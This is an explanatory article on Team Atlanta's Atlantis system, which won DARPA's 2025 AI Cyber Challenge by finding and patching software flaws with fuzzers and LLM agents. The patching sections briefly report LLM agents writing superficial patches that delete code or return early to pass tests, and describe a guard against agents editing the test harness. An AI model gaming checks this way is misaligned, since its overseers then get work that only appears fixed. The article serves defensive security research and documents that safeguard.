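# Team Atlanta and Atlantis, the winning system of the 2025 DARPA AI Cyber Challenge

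## The team, the competition and the task

Team Atlanta is a group of researchers and engineers from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, KAIST and POSTECH. In August 2025 it won the final of the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), a two-year contest that the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) organised with its health counterpart, ARPA-H. The team's entry, Atlantis, finished ahead of six other finalists: Trail of Bits, Theori, All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain, Shellphish, 42-b3yond-6ug and Lacrosse. Each of the seven teams built a cyber reasoning system, a program that finds and repairs security flaws in other software without human intervention.

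### What the systems had to do

A small C library that reads photo files might set aside 64 bytes of memory for a photo's caption. The file contains the caption's length just before the caption itself, and the library copies that many bytes without checking whether they fit. A 5,000-byte caption would then overwrite whatever lies next in memory, and an attacker who chooses those bytes carefully may be able to take control of the program.

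A person reading the code might notice that a length check is missing. The usual automatic method, fuzzing, instead runs the library on a very large number of generated files to see which ones make it fail. A library does not run by itself, so the fuzzer needs a harness, a small program that feeds each generated input to one part of the software under test. It also needs a way to detect the damage, because a program that has overwritten its own memory often keeps running with no visible error. Testers therefore build in a sanitizer, a check that stops the program as soon as a fault such as an illegal memory access occurs.

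Java already prevents most memory errors of this kind, so sanitizers for Java look for other problems, such as outside input that ends up in a system command. These are harder to distinguish from intended features. In an August 2024 blog post, Team Atlanta gave the example of Jenkins, a Java tool for automating software builds, which runs commands as part of its normal operation.

The file with the 5,000-byte caption is a proof of vulnerability (PoV), an input that demonstrates a flaw by making the software fail. Producing one is much harder than pointing at a suspicious line, a difference that Taesoo Kim, the Georgia Tech professor who leads the team, stressed in an episode of OpenSSF's podcast *What's in the SOSS?*. The input must reach the faulty code, so in the example the file has to pass for a photograph before its caption can do any harm. The next step is to patch the flaw. Here that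 would take a line or two that rejects captions longer than 64 bytes, provided that the library still reads ordinary photographs afterwards.

The organisers set this task on copies of real open-source projects, which they called challenge projects. Most of the flaws to be found were planted vulnerabilities, which the organisers had inserted. According to *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of the competition by organisers and competitors, the organisers modelled these flaws on old, published bugs but wrote them afresh so that an AI model could not simply recall a bug from its training data. The systems could also score with zero-days, flaws already in the real projects that the maintainers did not know about.

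Cyber reasoning systems are older than the AI models that AIxCC promoted. *OSS-CRS* (2026) traces the concept to DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge of 2014 to 2016, in which rival systems attacked and defended compiled programs on an artificial platform with only seven system calls (the requests a program can make of its operating system). AIxCC used the source code of software in everyday use, had each system work separately instead of attacking the others, and gave every team access to large language models (LLMs), which are AI models trained on text and code.

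### Taesoo Kim and his team

Most members of Team Atlanta came from Kim's Systems Software & Security Lab (SSLab) at Georgia Tech or were one step removed from it. The team began preparing in October 2023, two months after DARPA announced the contest. The original team included friends from the security firm Zellic, who left in early 2024 to compete in a separate track for small businesses. That track came with $1 million in support, and neither Georgia Tech nor Samsung was eligible for it.

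The team's membership changed several times. Shortly before the semifinal, Georgia Tech (2024) described a group of 25 that also represented New York University. By the final, the team represented four institutions, and the technical report on the winning system, *ATLANTIS* by Kim, Han and colleagues (2025), has 46 authors. Georgia Tech contributed Kim and many of his doctoral students. Samsung Research contributed engineers and, in the early months, an in-house code model that the team hoped to train further on past security bugs. KAIST contributed Insu Yun's Hacking Lab, which specialises in analysing compiled programs and finding and exploiting their flaws automatically. POSTECH contributed more researchers.

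"Everyone is originally from Georgia Tech in one way or another," Kim said of the team in a podcast that Georgia Tech's *All In for AI Cyber Challenge Finals in Las Vegas* quotes. Yun, for example, took his doctorate there in 2020. He also won DEF CON's hacking contest in 2015 and 2018, according to his own page, *Insu Yun (윤인수)*.

Kim studied at KAIST and then at MIT, where his doctoral work was on detecting and recovering from intrusions into computer systems. He joined Georgia Tech in 2014 and became a full professor in 2022, according to Seoul National University's page on him, *Taesoo Kim*. Starting in a sabbatical year, he also worked as a vice president at Samsung Research, where he led development of an operating system for a secure element, a chip that guards sensitive data. His research is in systems security, and fuzzing is a recurring subject. The news list of the Systems Software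 & Security Lab includes the $100,000 Internet Defense Prize in 2015, a win at the Pwn2Own contest in 2020 for breaking into Apple's Safari browser, and a 2023 paper on autofz, a system that combines several fuzzers. The same principle of running different tools side by side later shaped Atlantis.

Several members had also worked on Crspy, one of the seven finalist systems in DARPA's earlier contest in 2016. They remembered how much the scoring rules had determined the outcome. Systems that concentrated on keeping their services available tended to score higher than systems that fixed bugs. The members therefore entered AIxCC expecting the rules to matter as much as the technology.

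After the 2025 win, Kim and several colleagues moved together to Microsoft, and he is on leave from Georgia Tech. He was Microsoft's vice president of agentic security by 13 May 2026, when SiliconANGLE (2026) reported on the vulnerability-finding system his group had built there. In an interview for Microsoft's *From research to reality*, he said access to code was a main reason for choosing the company, since it owns Windows and GitHub, one of the world's largest collections of source code.

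### The semifinal, and a change of mind about LLMs

Kim has often said that his team started out sceptical of AI. On the OpenSSF podcast, he recalled that the members had tested every LLM service then available against their own benchmark, found them all unusable and decided to avoid them. The team's August 2024 post describes a more hopeful start. In it, the members wrote that they had expected the organisers to favour LLMs, had planned to fine-tune models on security bugs, and within four or five months had an LLM-based system, Skynet, that did surprisingly well on their benchmark.

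By that account, the team changed its plan because of a rule. After the kick-off in March 2024, the team learned that a PoV had to be an input that triggers the bug, and that a convincing description of the faulty code would not count. A fuzzer that finds a bug almost always has such an input already, so the team turned to fuzzing. The 2024 post was written much closer to the events and is probably the better guide to what the team intended. In both accounts, the semifinal system relied mainly on traditional tools.

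The semifinal took place in August 2024 at DEF CON 32. A member of 42-b3yond-6ug recalled in *Two-year Recap* (2025) that each system ran just once, for a day, on a budget hundreds of times smaller than in the final. The organisers had planted 59 vulnerabilities in five projects: the Linux kernel, the web server Nginx, the database SQLite3, Jenkins, and Apache Tika, which extracts text from documents. DARPA (2024) announced that the systems together found 22 of them and patched 15, and that the seven best teams went through to the final with $2 million each.

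Atlantis earned six achievement badges. Team Atlanta's first account lists five for being the first to find a bug and one for a patch, although a later post on the same blog counts six "first bloods". The system also found a bug in SQLite3 that nobody had planted. Its Java component struggled with Tika, and it found nothing in the Linux kernel, where the team had spent most of its engineering effort. Team Atlanta thought at the time that no system had worked properly on the kernel, but 42-b3yond-6ug found a bug there, according to one of its members. DARPA's statement that every project had produced at least one discovery supports this.

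Kim's opinion of LLMs improved around the semifinal. His team had been giving models source code in which it had replaced meaningful names with meaningless words. Earlier models could not follow the code at all. Newer ones could work out what it did, even though the team had written it for the test and it could not have been in any model's training data. Over the next year, the team added LLMs to most parts of Atlantis while keeping the fuzzers and other traditional tools.

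The seven finalists came from a field of 91 registered teams, 39 of which took part in the semifinal, according to KAIST's *Professor Yun Insu's Lab (as a Part of Team Atlanta) Advances to Finals*. The figure of 42 in the technical report and many later accounts is the number of teams that qualified for the semifinal, according to Georgia Tech's *Cybersecurity Team Wins $2 Million in Grand Challenge Semi-Final*, so three qualifiers apparently did not compete.

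### The 2025 final

For the final the organisers dropped the Linux kernel and took all their projects from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that fuzzes open-source software around the clock. Projects in OSS-Fuzz come with build instructions and harnesses in a standard form, which spared the teams much of the preparatory engineering. The organisers also held three unscored rehearsals, or exhibition rounds, each larger than the one before. The technical report gives the terms for all four rounds:

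| Round | Start in 2025 | LLM budget | Computing budget | Most challenges at one time | Time per delta-scan | Time per full-scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exhibition 1 | 1 April | $10,000 | $20,000 | 2 | 48 hours | none set |
| Exhibition 2 | 6 May | $10,000 | $20,000 | 4 | 8 hours | 24 hours |
| Exhibition 3 | 5 June | $30,000 | $50,000 | 8 | 6 hours | 12 hours |
| Final | 26 June | $50,000 | $85,000 | 8 | 6 hours | 12 hours |

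In a full-scan challenge, the system searched a whole codebase, and any flaw it could reach through a harness counted. In a delta-scan challenge, the system was given a code change and had to find flaws that the change had introduced or made reachable. Full scans correspond to checking a new release, and delta scans to checking a proposed edit. A patch earned more points than a PoV. Systems could also earn points by judging whether machine-written warnings about the code were valid and by linking findings that belonged to the same flaw.

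Zhang and colleagues count 53 challenges in the final, based on the organisers' database. Five had no harness and were not scored. The other 48 were 16 full scans and 32 delta scans, on 14 projects in C and 10 in Java. The smallest project, libexif, reads the data stored inside photo files, much like the imaginary library above, and has about 16,000 lines of code. The largest, Wireshark, is a program for inspecting network traffic and has 4.9 million. The scored challenges contained 63 known vulnerabilities, nearly all of them planted. DARPA first announced 70 and later corrected the figure, but 70 still appears in the technical report and in KAIST's account of the win. Some challenges had no planted flaw and were included only for finding zero-days.

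According to *PatchIsland* (2026), teams could not intervene once they had deployed their systems, so a team whose system crashed on the second day could lose the rest of the round. The systems could reach the internet only for approved LLM services and whatever they needed to build themselves. They ran for about 143 hours over seven phases. The technical report gives 26 June as the start of the round, and Trail of Bits wrote on 2 July, in *Buckle up, Buttercup, AIxCC's scored round is underway!* (2025), that the contest had begun. The organisers had patches to examine by hand before the result came on 8 August.

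Each team had $85,000 to spend on Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service, and $50,000 on LLMs. Team Atlanta assigned about 74% of its LLM budget to finding vulnerabilities, 25% to patching and 1% to judging the machine-written warnings. It reserved a fifth of its Azure budget for overheads and planned to use the rest to give each full scan roughly 1,500 processor cores and each delta scan 3,000. Full scans had twice as long to run, so both types would get the same total computing time.

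The seven teams spent only $359,000 of their combined $945,000 budget in the final, and $82,000 of that went on LLMs, according to *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, the award-ceremony slides by the programme's manager, Carney. Development was a separate and much larger effort, for which every team received $100,000 in Azure credit and $50,000 in LLM credit from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and could buy more with its own money. Kim told Microsoft's interviewer that his team had put more than 100 billion tokens (the fragments of text in which LLM use is measured) through a single OpenAI model over the two years.

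### The prize money

Team Atlanta won $4 million for first place in the final. Trail of Bits received $3 million for second place and Theori $1.5 million for third, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). Team Atlanta had also won $2 million in the semifinal, for a total of $6 million. To accept any of this money, the team had to agree to publish its system as open-source software.

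In its post about the win, Team Atlanta pledged to give $2 million, half of the final prize, back to SSLab. The money is to pay for scholarships, research on autonomous security systems, and running Atlantis continuously on open-source projects.

Some accounts overstate the winnings. Tech Times reported in *Microsoft MDASH Gains Defender Integration at Build 2026* (2026) that the team won $29.5 million in 2024. Team Atlanta had only reached the final that year, and $29.5 million was the fund for the whole competition. The published awards add up to that sum: $1 million for each of seven entrants in the small-business track, $2 million for each of the seven finalists, and $8.5 million for the top three.

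## How Atlantis finds vulnerabilities

In the final, challenge projects reached Atlantis in overlapping batches, and nobody could step in if something broke. Atlantis therefore started a new copy of a program called the CP-Manager for each project that arrived, and ran each copy on its own machine. If one copy crashed, work on the other projects continued.

### From challenge project to verified PoV

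The manager first compiles the project. According to Kim and colleagues, a C project needs four builds: a standard one, one for the finder called Atlantis-Multilang, one that records which lines of code run on a given input, and one for a technique called concolic execution, explained below. The manager also locates every harness, because the number of harnesses affects how many machines the project needs.

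Next it divides the $50,000 LLM budget. The team reserved $500 for judging machine-written warnings, because the organisers had fixed the number of warnings in advance. Of the remaining $49,500, a quarter ($12,375) was for patching. Atlantis-Multilang, which worked on every project, had 37.5% ($18,562.50), and so did the specialist finder for the project's language, either Atlantis-C or Atlantis-Java.

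Each manager applied these proportions to its project's share, which it calculated from the money left and the number of projects still to come. An equal split over 53 challenges would have given each about $930, with roughly $230 for patching and $350 for each of the project's two finders. To enforce the limits, the manager gave every component its own access key to the LLM services. Unspent money became available to later projects. The manager also set aside some machines for patching and shared services, then divided the remaining computing budget equally between the two finders.

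When a finder reports a PoV, the manager runs it again in a copy of the organisers' test environment. Sanitizer alarms count, and so can time-outs and exhausted memory, which an attacker could use to take down a service. In a delta scan, the manager also runs the PoV on the code from before the change. If the old version fails too, the flaw was already there and the PoV scores no points.

A fuzzer can trigger one flaw with hundreds of different inputs. To remove repeats, the manager compares stack traces, which list the functions that were running when the program failed. Only a PoV that appears to be new goes to the organisers and the patching component, so good filtering saves money on patches.

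Both checks are easy to get wrong. Zhang and colleagues describe a flaw in systemd, the program that manages services on most Linux machines, that caused a crash only when the same input was run a second time. Systems that ran each input once discarded a valid PoV. In the proxy program shadowsocks-libev, five separate flaws in one function differed only by line number, so cruder filters treated them as one.

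### Three independent finders

Team Atlanta built three finders instead of one because it feared a single bug could disable the whole system. It followed N-version programming, an old engineering practice in which separate groups solve the same problem in different ways so that their solutions are unlikely to fail together. The finders exchange useful inputs but otherwise share little.

Atlantis-C and Atlantis-Multilang differ most in how much they alter the build. A compiler can insert extra code, called instrumentation, that reports what a program does as it runs. This gives a fuzzer better guidance, but real projects often fail to compile with it. When the team tried SymCC, a research tool that relies on instrumentation, on 411 C and C++ projects from OSS-Fuzz, 161 failed to build. After repairs, all but two worked. Atlantis-C accepted this risk, while Atlantis-Multilang changed the build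 as little as possible and relied more on LLMs.

**Atlantis-C** runs several fuzzers in parallel. Each makes small changes to sample inputs, called seeds, and keeps any changed input that reaches new code. Different fuzzers get stuck in different places, so Atlantis-C shares the useful inputs among them. Its preferred fuzzer, built with the LibAFL toolkit, is fast but fragile. If it fails more than ten times in a 20-minute slot, Atlantis-C replaces it with AFL++, which is more stable. If AFL++ also fails, Atlantis-C uses libFuzzer, the standard OSS-Fuzz tool, which is slow but reliable.

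In delta scans, Atlantis-C stops fuzzing harnesses that cannot reach the code change. To identify them with little compute, it compiles each harness before and after the change, with settings that make the compiler remove any code the harness can never run. If the two resulting programs are identical, the harness cannot reach the change.

Atlantis-C also uses directed fuzzing, which favours inputs that come closer to a chosen place in the code, such as a newly added line. A directed fuzzer can get stuck on the shortest route, so the team's version, Bullseye, also rewards inputs that pass through a wider spread of landmarks in the program. Kim and colleagues tested it on 11 targets from the competition's preparation rounds, with five nine-hour runs on each. Bullseye triggered a crash faster than AFL++ on seven targets and found more distinct crashes on nine. It triggered one flaw in the image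 library libtiff in four of five runs, while AFL++ never triggered it.

**Atlantis-Java** concentrates on calls to security-sensitive functions, known as sinks, such as those that open files or run system commands. One flaw planted in Jenkins for the semifinal shows why. To reach a sink that ran a command, an attacker had to send a web request with a header named "x-evil-backdoor" containing the right secret phrase. The Java sanitizer raised an alarm only if the command was called "jazze", so a fuzzer could reach the sink without triggering the alarm.

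The team fuzzed 42 Java vulnerabilities from its own benchmark for eight hours, with more than 100 processor cores per harness. The fuzzers reached the sink in 31 cases but triggered the flaw in only 15. For the 16 flaws they reached but did not trigger, a component called ExpKit gave an LLM the input that had reached the sink, the source code on the path to it and a description of what would count as an exploit. The LLM's answers led to working exploits for 13 of the 16, six of them after a single query.

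Concolic execution (from "concrete" and "symbolic") is another way past such obstacles. The program runs on an actual input while a second layer records, as formulas, how each decision depends on the input's bytes. For example, a flaw planted in Apache Commons Compress would trigger only if the timestamp in a compressed file equalled 1731695077. Random guesses at a four-byte number would succeed about once in four billion tries. A concolic engine records the equation, and a solver works out the four bytes directly.

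The team wrote its own concolic engine for Java because the existing ones supported only old versions of Java or broke on production software. In one test, it raised branch coverage by about 9.5% over what an hour of fuzzing had achieved. The method takes a lot of computation when a check sits inside a loop, because every pass adds another formula, so the engine keeps only a few formulas from any one place in the program.

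**Atlantis-Multilang** can in principle work on any language that OSS-Fuzz supports. It has six ways of generating inputs, which differ in how much they depend on LLMs. If the LLM services failed or the money ran out, its ordinary fuzzer could keep running on its own.

### Three ways of using LLMs

Team Atlanta divides its uses of LLMs into three categories by how much it trusted the model. In the first, which it calls "LLM-augmented", the model improves an ordinary tool. For example, DeepGenerator, a component of both Atlantis-C and Atlantis-Java, writes seed inputs for the fuzzers. An LLM agent reads the harness and the code it calls to determine what input the program expects, then writes a short Python script that generates many such inputs. Once the team has paid for the LLM to write the script, running it costs little more than processor time. In ten-minute trials on Java projects,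 the new seeds increased code coverage by more than 40% on over a fifth of the projects.

The second use, "LLM-opinionated", treats the model's answers as hints that may be wrong. An LLM infers the input format and describes it in Testlang, a language the team designed for this purpose. For the photo library in the earlier example, a Testlang description might specify a number followed by a caption of that many bytes. Atlantis can then generate files that pass for photographs, or files that deliberately break one rule and follow the rest. The LLM also names the lines of code that the inputs should reach, and Atlantis reports whether they did, so that the LLM can revise its description. A mistaken format wastes time but does not produce a false PoV, because an input still has to make the program fail.

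In the third, "LLM-driven", agents work on their own. The agents in Atlantis-Multilang's MLLA (Multi-Language LLM Agent) trace the calls leading from a harness to risky code, judge whether a suspected flaw is real, and write an input or a script to trigger it. The ordinary fuzzer also gives priority to seeds that run the lines leading to a flaw the agents suspect. Since the agents can be wrong, the fuzzer uses this ranking only half the time. A quarter of the time it picks from all seeds that have run at least one relevant line, and the remaining quarter it picks entirely at random.

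Kim considers this mixture one of the system's strengths. In The Record's *AI Cyber Challenge winners at DEF CON 2025* (2025), he said that "giving up on traditional tools is not the way to go" and that AI could use them to navigate source code.

Team Atlanta's *Autonomously Uncovering and Fixing a Hidden Vulnerability in SQLite3* describes the unplanted bug that the 2024 version of Atlantis found in SQLite3's text search code during the semifinal. That code expected its options in pairs, a name followed by a value. If a user gave the name "case_sensitive" without a value, SQLite3 read one place past the end of the list and crashed. A single valid database command was enough to trigger the bug.

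Atlantis also wrote a patch that rejected the missing value. The repair took about 15 minutes, including compiling and testing. The bug earned no points because the semifinal rules did not reward finding unknown flaws. Team Atlanta credits the discovery to an LLM-based system but does not specify which component found the bug, so the case is better evidence that the system worked on real software than that LLMs were responsible.

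### What each finder contributed in the final

The logs from the final give a more detailed picture. Kim and colleagues count 1,003 PoVs in them, of which 118 passed the organisers' automatic verification:

| Source of the PoV | Verified PoVs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Atlantis-Multilang: ordinary fuzzer | 58 | 49.2% |
| Atlantis-Multilang: seeds supplied with the project | 9 | 7.6% |
| Atlantis-Multilang: Testlang | 8 | 6.8% |
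| Atlantis-Multilang: MLLA agents | 7 | 5.9% |
| Atlantis-Multilang: concolic execution | 2 | 1.7% |
| Atlantis-C | 18 | 15.3% |
| Atlantis-Java | 15 | 12.7% |
| Unknown | 1 | 0.8% |

Atlantis-Multilang thus accounted for about 71% of the verified PoVs across C and Java. The figures are approximate because unstable servers cut some logs short, and the 118 include PoVs that the organisers may later have rejected or counted as duplicates. Team Atlanta's blog posts give slightly different shares, 69.2% in *Atlantis-Multilang (UniAFL)* and 73% in *Atlantis Infrastructure*. The Java results are also incomplete because Atlantis failed without warning on every challenge based on Apache POI, a library for Microsoft Office files. Those challenges held 7 of the 23 Java vulnerabilities.

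The finder that used LLMs most heavily still got most of its results from its ordinary fuzzer. Testlang and the MLLA agents together produced under 13% of the verified PoVs, and another LLM component, which supplied likely keywords to insert into inputs, produced none.

The table may understate what the LLMs did, because it credits only the component that produced the final input. If an LLM-written seed reaches a new part of the program and the fuzzer then changes one byte and causes a crash, the fuzzer gets the credit. Team Atlanta reports that the other components repeatedly helped when the ordinary fuzzer had stalled. Its counts from internal test rounds offer mixed support for this. In the main pool of seeds, the ordinary fuzzer contributed 69.9% and the MLLA agents 2.2%. Testlang, which had its own pool, contributed 42.7%, much more than its eight PoVs would suggest.

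### Comparison with plain fuzzing

Zhang and colleagues measured how much a fuzzer could find without LLMs. They ran the ordinary fuzzer from Atlantis-Multilang in the laboratory on the harnesses that could reach the final's 63 known vulnerabilities, giving each harness 16 processor cores for up to six hours. They repeated this three times and counted a vulnerability as found if any run triggered it.

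Plain fuzzing found 34 of the 63 vulnerabilities: 30 of 40 in C, but only 4 of 23 in Java. Java programs often require inputs with a strict structure, such as valid XML, and the sample inputs supplied with the Java projects were poorer. Many of the Java flaws also caused time-outs or exhausted memory, which fuzzers handle badly. The figure for C was high partly because the organisers had made most flaws in Wireshark, systemd and shadowsocks-libev easy to trigger, in order to test patching and the removal of duplicates.

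Six of the seven finalists each found between 7 and 16 vulnerabilities that plain fuzzing had missed. Together they found 22, 8 in C and 14 in Java. Fifteen were in delta scans, where the systems could use the code change to narrow their search. Others needed an input in a strict format, such as a PDF with an embedded form, or one that would satisfy a condition after the program decoded or decompressed it.

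Zhang and colleagues attribute most of this advantage to LLMs. Their best evidence is that Trail of Bits, Theori and All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain added little but LLM components to basic fuzzing, yet all three found several flaws that the plain fuzzer could not. Classic directed fuzzing made no visible difference in delta scans, where it should have helped most. Only Atlantis and 42-b3yond-6ug used it, and neither found a delta-scan flaw that every system without it missed. So although Bullseye did well in the team's own tests, it gave no detectable advantage in the final.

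Neither plain fuzzing nor any finalist found the remaining seven vulnerabilities. Two were in the data-transfer tool curl, and triggering them required several steps of encryption or similar arithmetic, in which LLMs tend to accumulate errors. The other five were in PDFBox, a Java library for PDF files, where one easily triggered time-out kept stopping the fuzzer before it could reach deeper code.

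On this evidence, LLMs made little difference to finding many of the C flaws, which a fuzzer could find without them, but mattered much more in Java and in delta scans. The first of two reservations about this conclusion is that the study is not independent of the winning team. Kim initiated and directed it, members of Team Atlanta carried out the fuzzing experiment and wrote much of the text, and a gift from the team and money from ARPA-H helped pay for it. The other authors include organisers from the company Kudu Dynamics and members of two rival teams, All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain and Lacrosse, who checked the descriptions of the systems. The authors also sent draft sections to all seven teams, three of which confirmed them.

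The second reservation is that a longer run, a different fuzzer or better seeds might have found more than 34 vulnerabilities without any LLM. The study also has no ablation, a test in which researchers remove one component at a time and measure how much worse the system performs. Zhang and colleagues agree that the most accurate method would be to move all the techniques onto one platform and test them with equal resources. They judged this too expensive for their study and left it to later work such as OSS-CRS, the team's framework for running and combining these systems.

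## How Atlantis writes, tests and submits patches

After the CP-Manager confirms a new PoV, it sends the patching component the input and the names of the project, harness and sanitizer. Another machine can use these to reproduce the failure.

### The repair loop

The patching component first runs the PoV on versions of the program that it has already patched. If an earlier patch stops the failure, Atlantis treats the PoV as a duplicate and writes no new patch. This check catches duplicates that the comparison of stack traces missed. If no earlier patch works, Atlantis sends the PoV to four machines that run agents, which are LLMs that call tools such as code search or a compiler and act on the results.

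An agent starts from the crash report, which names the fault and includes a stack trace. The cause is often in a different part of the code from the crash. In the photo library from the earlier example, the sanitizer would stop the program where it copies the caption, but the missing check might belong in an earlier function that reads the caption's length. The agent therefore looks up functions, finds where the program calls them and opens related files before it writes a change.

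Atlantis then rebuilds the program and reruns the PoV and the project's own tests. If the program does not compile, still fails on the PoV or breaks a test, the agent receives the error output and tries again. When an agent succeeds, the main patching machine repeats the build and the PoV run. It also rejects any patch that changes the harness or any file other than source code, since an agent could otherwise stop a crash by changing the test instead of the program.

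Some flaws give an agent little information. A Java program stuck in an endless loop, for example, usually times out without producing a stack trace. Atlantis runs the program again and records its active functions 30 times, because those that keep reappearing probably contain the loop. Builds also slow patching, because every attempt requires a new one. *PatchIsland*, a paper by team members on the patching component of that name, reports that reusing earlier compilation results cut build time by 55% across 107 C projects.

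### Several agents, and the first valid patch

Kim and colleagues list six agents that the team built: Martian, MultiRetrieval, Prism, Vincent, ClaudeLike and Eraser. Zhang and colleagues count eight because they include two open-source tools, Aider and SWE-agent. *PatchIsland* describes five of the team's own six, leaving out Eraser, which used the team's own fine-tuned model.

The team ran several agents because none was best on every flaw and any of them could break down on an unfamiliar project. It tested them on 22 flaws in four C projects, a set it assembled after finishing the agents. MultiRetrieval patched 20. Martian and ClaudeLike failed on most of the flaws they tried, but both patched one of the two that MultiRetrieval missed. Aider, a much simpler tool that does not keep revising its work, patched the other.

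A larger test in *PatchIsland* points to a smaller benefit from combining agents. The team ran its five in-house agents five times each on 92 planted vulnerabilities from the final's published challenge set. Prism and MultiRetrieval each patched 84 of them in at least one run, and all five agents together patched 87. Five runs of either Prism or MultiRetrieval were therefore nearly as effective as five runs of every agent.

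The case that using several agents improves reliability is stronger. During the final, Martian sometimes failed because a code-navigation server did not start, and MultiRetrieval sometimes could not work because it had reached an LLM provider's usage limit. Other agents still produced patches. But having several agents did not protect against failures in the parts they shared. In the systemd project, a broken symbolic link (a file pointing to another file that does not exist) stopped the coordinating program from starting. Atlantis had PoVs for three planted flaws in that project but patched none of them.

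Atlantis submits the first valid patch that any agent returns, because the scoring rules rewarded speed and waiting for every agent would have let one stalled machine hold up the rest. It can therefore submit a careless patch before a better one arrives. The team had seen some agents quickly remove the faulty function or make it return early, which passes the checks if a project has few tests.

To reduce this risk, each machine runs its agents one after another, starting with those most likely to write correct patches. Agents running at the same time on different machines use different LLM providers, so one provider's usage limit does not stop them all. In the team's tests, the first-choice agent produced 91% of the successful patches.

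### MultiRetrieval and Vincent

MultiRetrieval leaves most decisions to the LLM, which chooses whether to request more code or write a patch. The system replies with the code or the test results, all in one continuous conversation. It allows up to ten rounds of testing, not counting requests for code. A search for a function's name normally returns the whole function, but the system falls back on a plain text search when the parser cannot read the code. On difficult flaws, the conversation can become too long for the model to process. Prism, a later design, avoids this by dividing the work among three groups of agents that pass each other only short reports.

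Vincent works in three fixed stages, in which it looks for the cause, lists rules that the project's code seems to follow, and then writes a patch. The team added the middle stage after its other agents kept failing to fix a flaw in the web server Nginx. An attacker could send a request with three "Prefer" headers, although Nginx allows only one. On the second header, Nginx released a piece of memory but kept its address, and on the third it released the same memory again.

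The agents typically added one line that erased the address. This prevented the double release named in the crash report, but Nginx would still process a request it should have refused. The correct patch also rejects the request and returns an error. Vincent's list of rules for this flaw included one requiring such headers to appear only once and another on how Nginx should respond to invalid ones. An agent that reads only the crash report has no reason to consider either rule.

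Kim and colleagues tested both agents on 34 vulnerabilities from the third exhibition round. Vincent produced patches that passed the automatic checks for all 34, and MultiRetrieval did so for 33, usually for less than a dollar each. The team had kept improving the agents after seeing these vulnerabilities, so the scores are probably higher than they would be on new ones.

### A small model that chooses what to read

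Another Nginx flaw, from the semifinal, led the team to train its own model. Aider kept writing patches that did not compile because it lacked the definitions of two data types. Adding them raised the number of patches that compiled from 5 to 18 out of 20. Giving an LLM the entire codebase would be too expensive and usually impossible, so the team trained a small model to choose which definitions to read.

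The model, based on Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, receives a summary of the crash and lists functions or data types to look up. The system adds their definitions and runs the model again, for up to four rounds. A larger general-purpose LLM then writes the patch from the collected code.

The team trained the small model with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a reward. The small model earned some reward for well-formed requests, but the main reward depended on whether the larger LLM's patch compiled, preserved the program's functions and removed the flaw.

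For each flaw, the model made 12 attempts, and the training method, GRPO, compared each attempt's reward with the group's average:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose one attempt leads to a sound patch and scores 1, while the other 11 score 0. The average is 0.083 and the standard deviation is 0.276, so the successful attempt has an advantage of about 3.3 and each of the others has about −0.3. Training then strongly favours the requests made in the successful attempt. A further term penalises the model for moving too far from its original behaviour.

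The training set contained only seven flaws, all in C. The model worked on them one at a time and tended to forget what it had learned from earlier ones as it moved on. Later versions led to fewer patches that failed to compile, but Kim and colleagues give no results for Eraser in the final. Only one other finalist fine-tuned an open model, and it did not use that model in the final.

### Points, penalties and bundles

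The scoring rules were meant to reflect how much work a submission would save a developer. Zhang and colleagues give these ranges:

| Submission | Points |
|---|---|
| PoV | 1 to 2 |
| Patch | 3 to 6 |
| Assessment of a static-analysis report | 0.5 to 1 |
| Bundle | −7 to +7 |

The systems had to judge static-analysis reports, which are machine-written warnings. A bundle links the PoV, patch and report assessment for one vulnerability. PoVs, patches and report assessments earned full points at the start of a challenge and half at the deadline. Bundles did not lose value over time, and a system could revise them until the deadline. A complete answer submitted promptly was worth up to 16 points per vulnerability, with only 2 of those for the PoV.

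An accuracy multiplier then reduced the total for each challenge. The multiplier was 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where r is the share of correct submissions. Because the formula raises the share of wrong submissions to the fourth power, a small share of them lowers the score very little. On a challenge worth 10 points, a system that was right 91% of the time would lose less than a thousandth of a point. At 50% it would lose about 0.6 points, at 40% about 1.3 and at 20% about 4.1.

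The organisers calculated the multiplier separately for each challenge. Wrong patches on one challenge therefore did not reduce a system's points on others, which made occasional risks acceptable.

The competition also penalized teams for submitting several patches for the same flaw, so Atlantis tried to make each patch cover as many PoVs as possible. In shadowsocks-libev, the JSON parser had the same length error in its handling of "true", "false" and "null". The PoV triggered only the first error, but Atlantis's patch corrected all three.

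Atlantis built its bundles around PoVs. Each patch began with a PoV, so the system could usually match the two, and it added a report assessment when it found one that matched. Zhang and colleagues count 35 correct bundles out of 36, which earned 136.2 points, over a third of Atlantis's total. Across all the teams, 8 of 99 bundles were wrong, seven because a patch failed and one because it linked findings that did not belong together.

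Atlantis was equally cautious with static-analysis reports, calling one valid only if a PoV or patch matched it and otherwise submitting no assessment. It therefore could not earn points for recognising the five invalid reports among the 13 that the organisers sent. Six of its eight assessments were correct. In the other two, it wrongly matched a PoV to an invalid report.

### Patching without a PoV

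The rules of the final allowed a system to patch a flaw it had not triggered. In the semifinal, teams had needed their own PoV, which disadvantaged systems that were better at patching than at finding flaws. For the final, the organisers tested patches against all teams' PoVs. Theori, All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain and Lacrosse patched flaws without their own PoV, but Atlantis did not.

The argument for patching a flaw without first triggering it is that some flaws are much easier to remove than to trigger. The organisers had planted a backdoor in curl and labelled it with the word "flag", so an LLM reading the code could find and delete it. To trigger it, a system had to send data in a strict format and reach the code through an indirect function call, which makes the route harder to trace.

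Patching without a PoV is risky because the system has no crash report to work from and cannot check whether its patch stops the failure. It may even be patching code that has no flaw. Theori limited the risk by waiting at least 45 minutes before submitting such a patch and by taking into account how well its PoV-based patches had done. But if points fell at an even rate, a 45-minute delay in a six-hour delta scan would have reduced a patch's value by about 6%.

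Theori had 63 counted patches in the final, 20 of them correct. Trail of Bits, which also required a PoV, had 19 correct out of 24. The two teams earned almost the same points for patches, 101.6 and 100.9, but Theori lost 16.3 points to accuracy penalties, which kept it out of second place. Atlantis had 31 correct patches out of 37 and lost 0.4 points to the multiplier. To achieve that accuracy, it gave up the chance to score on flaws it could recognise but not trigger.

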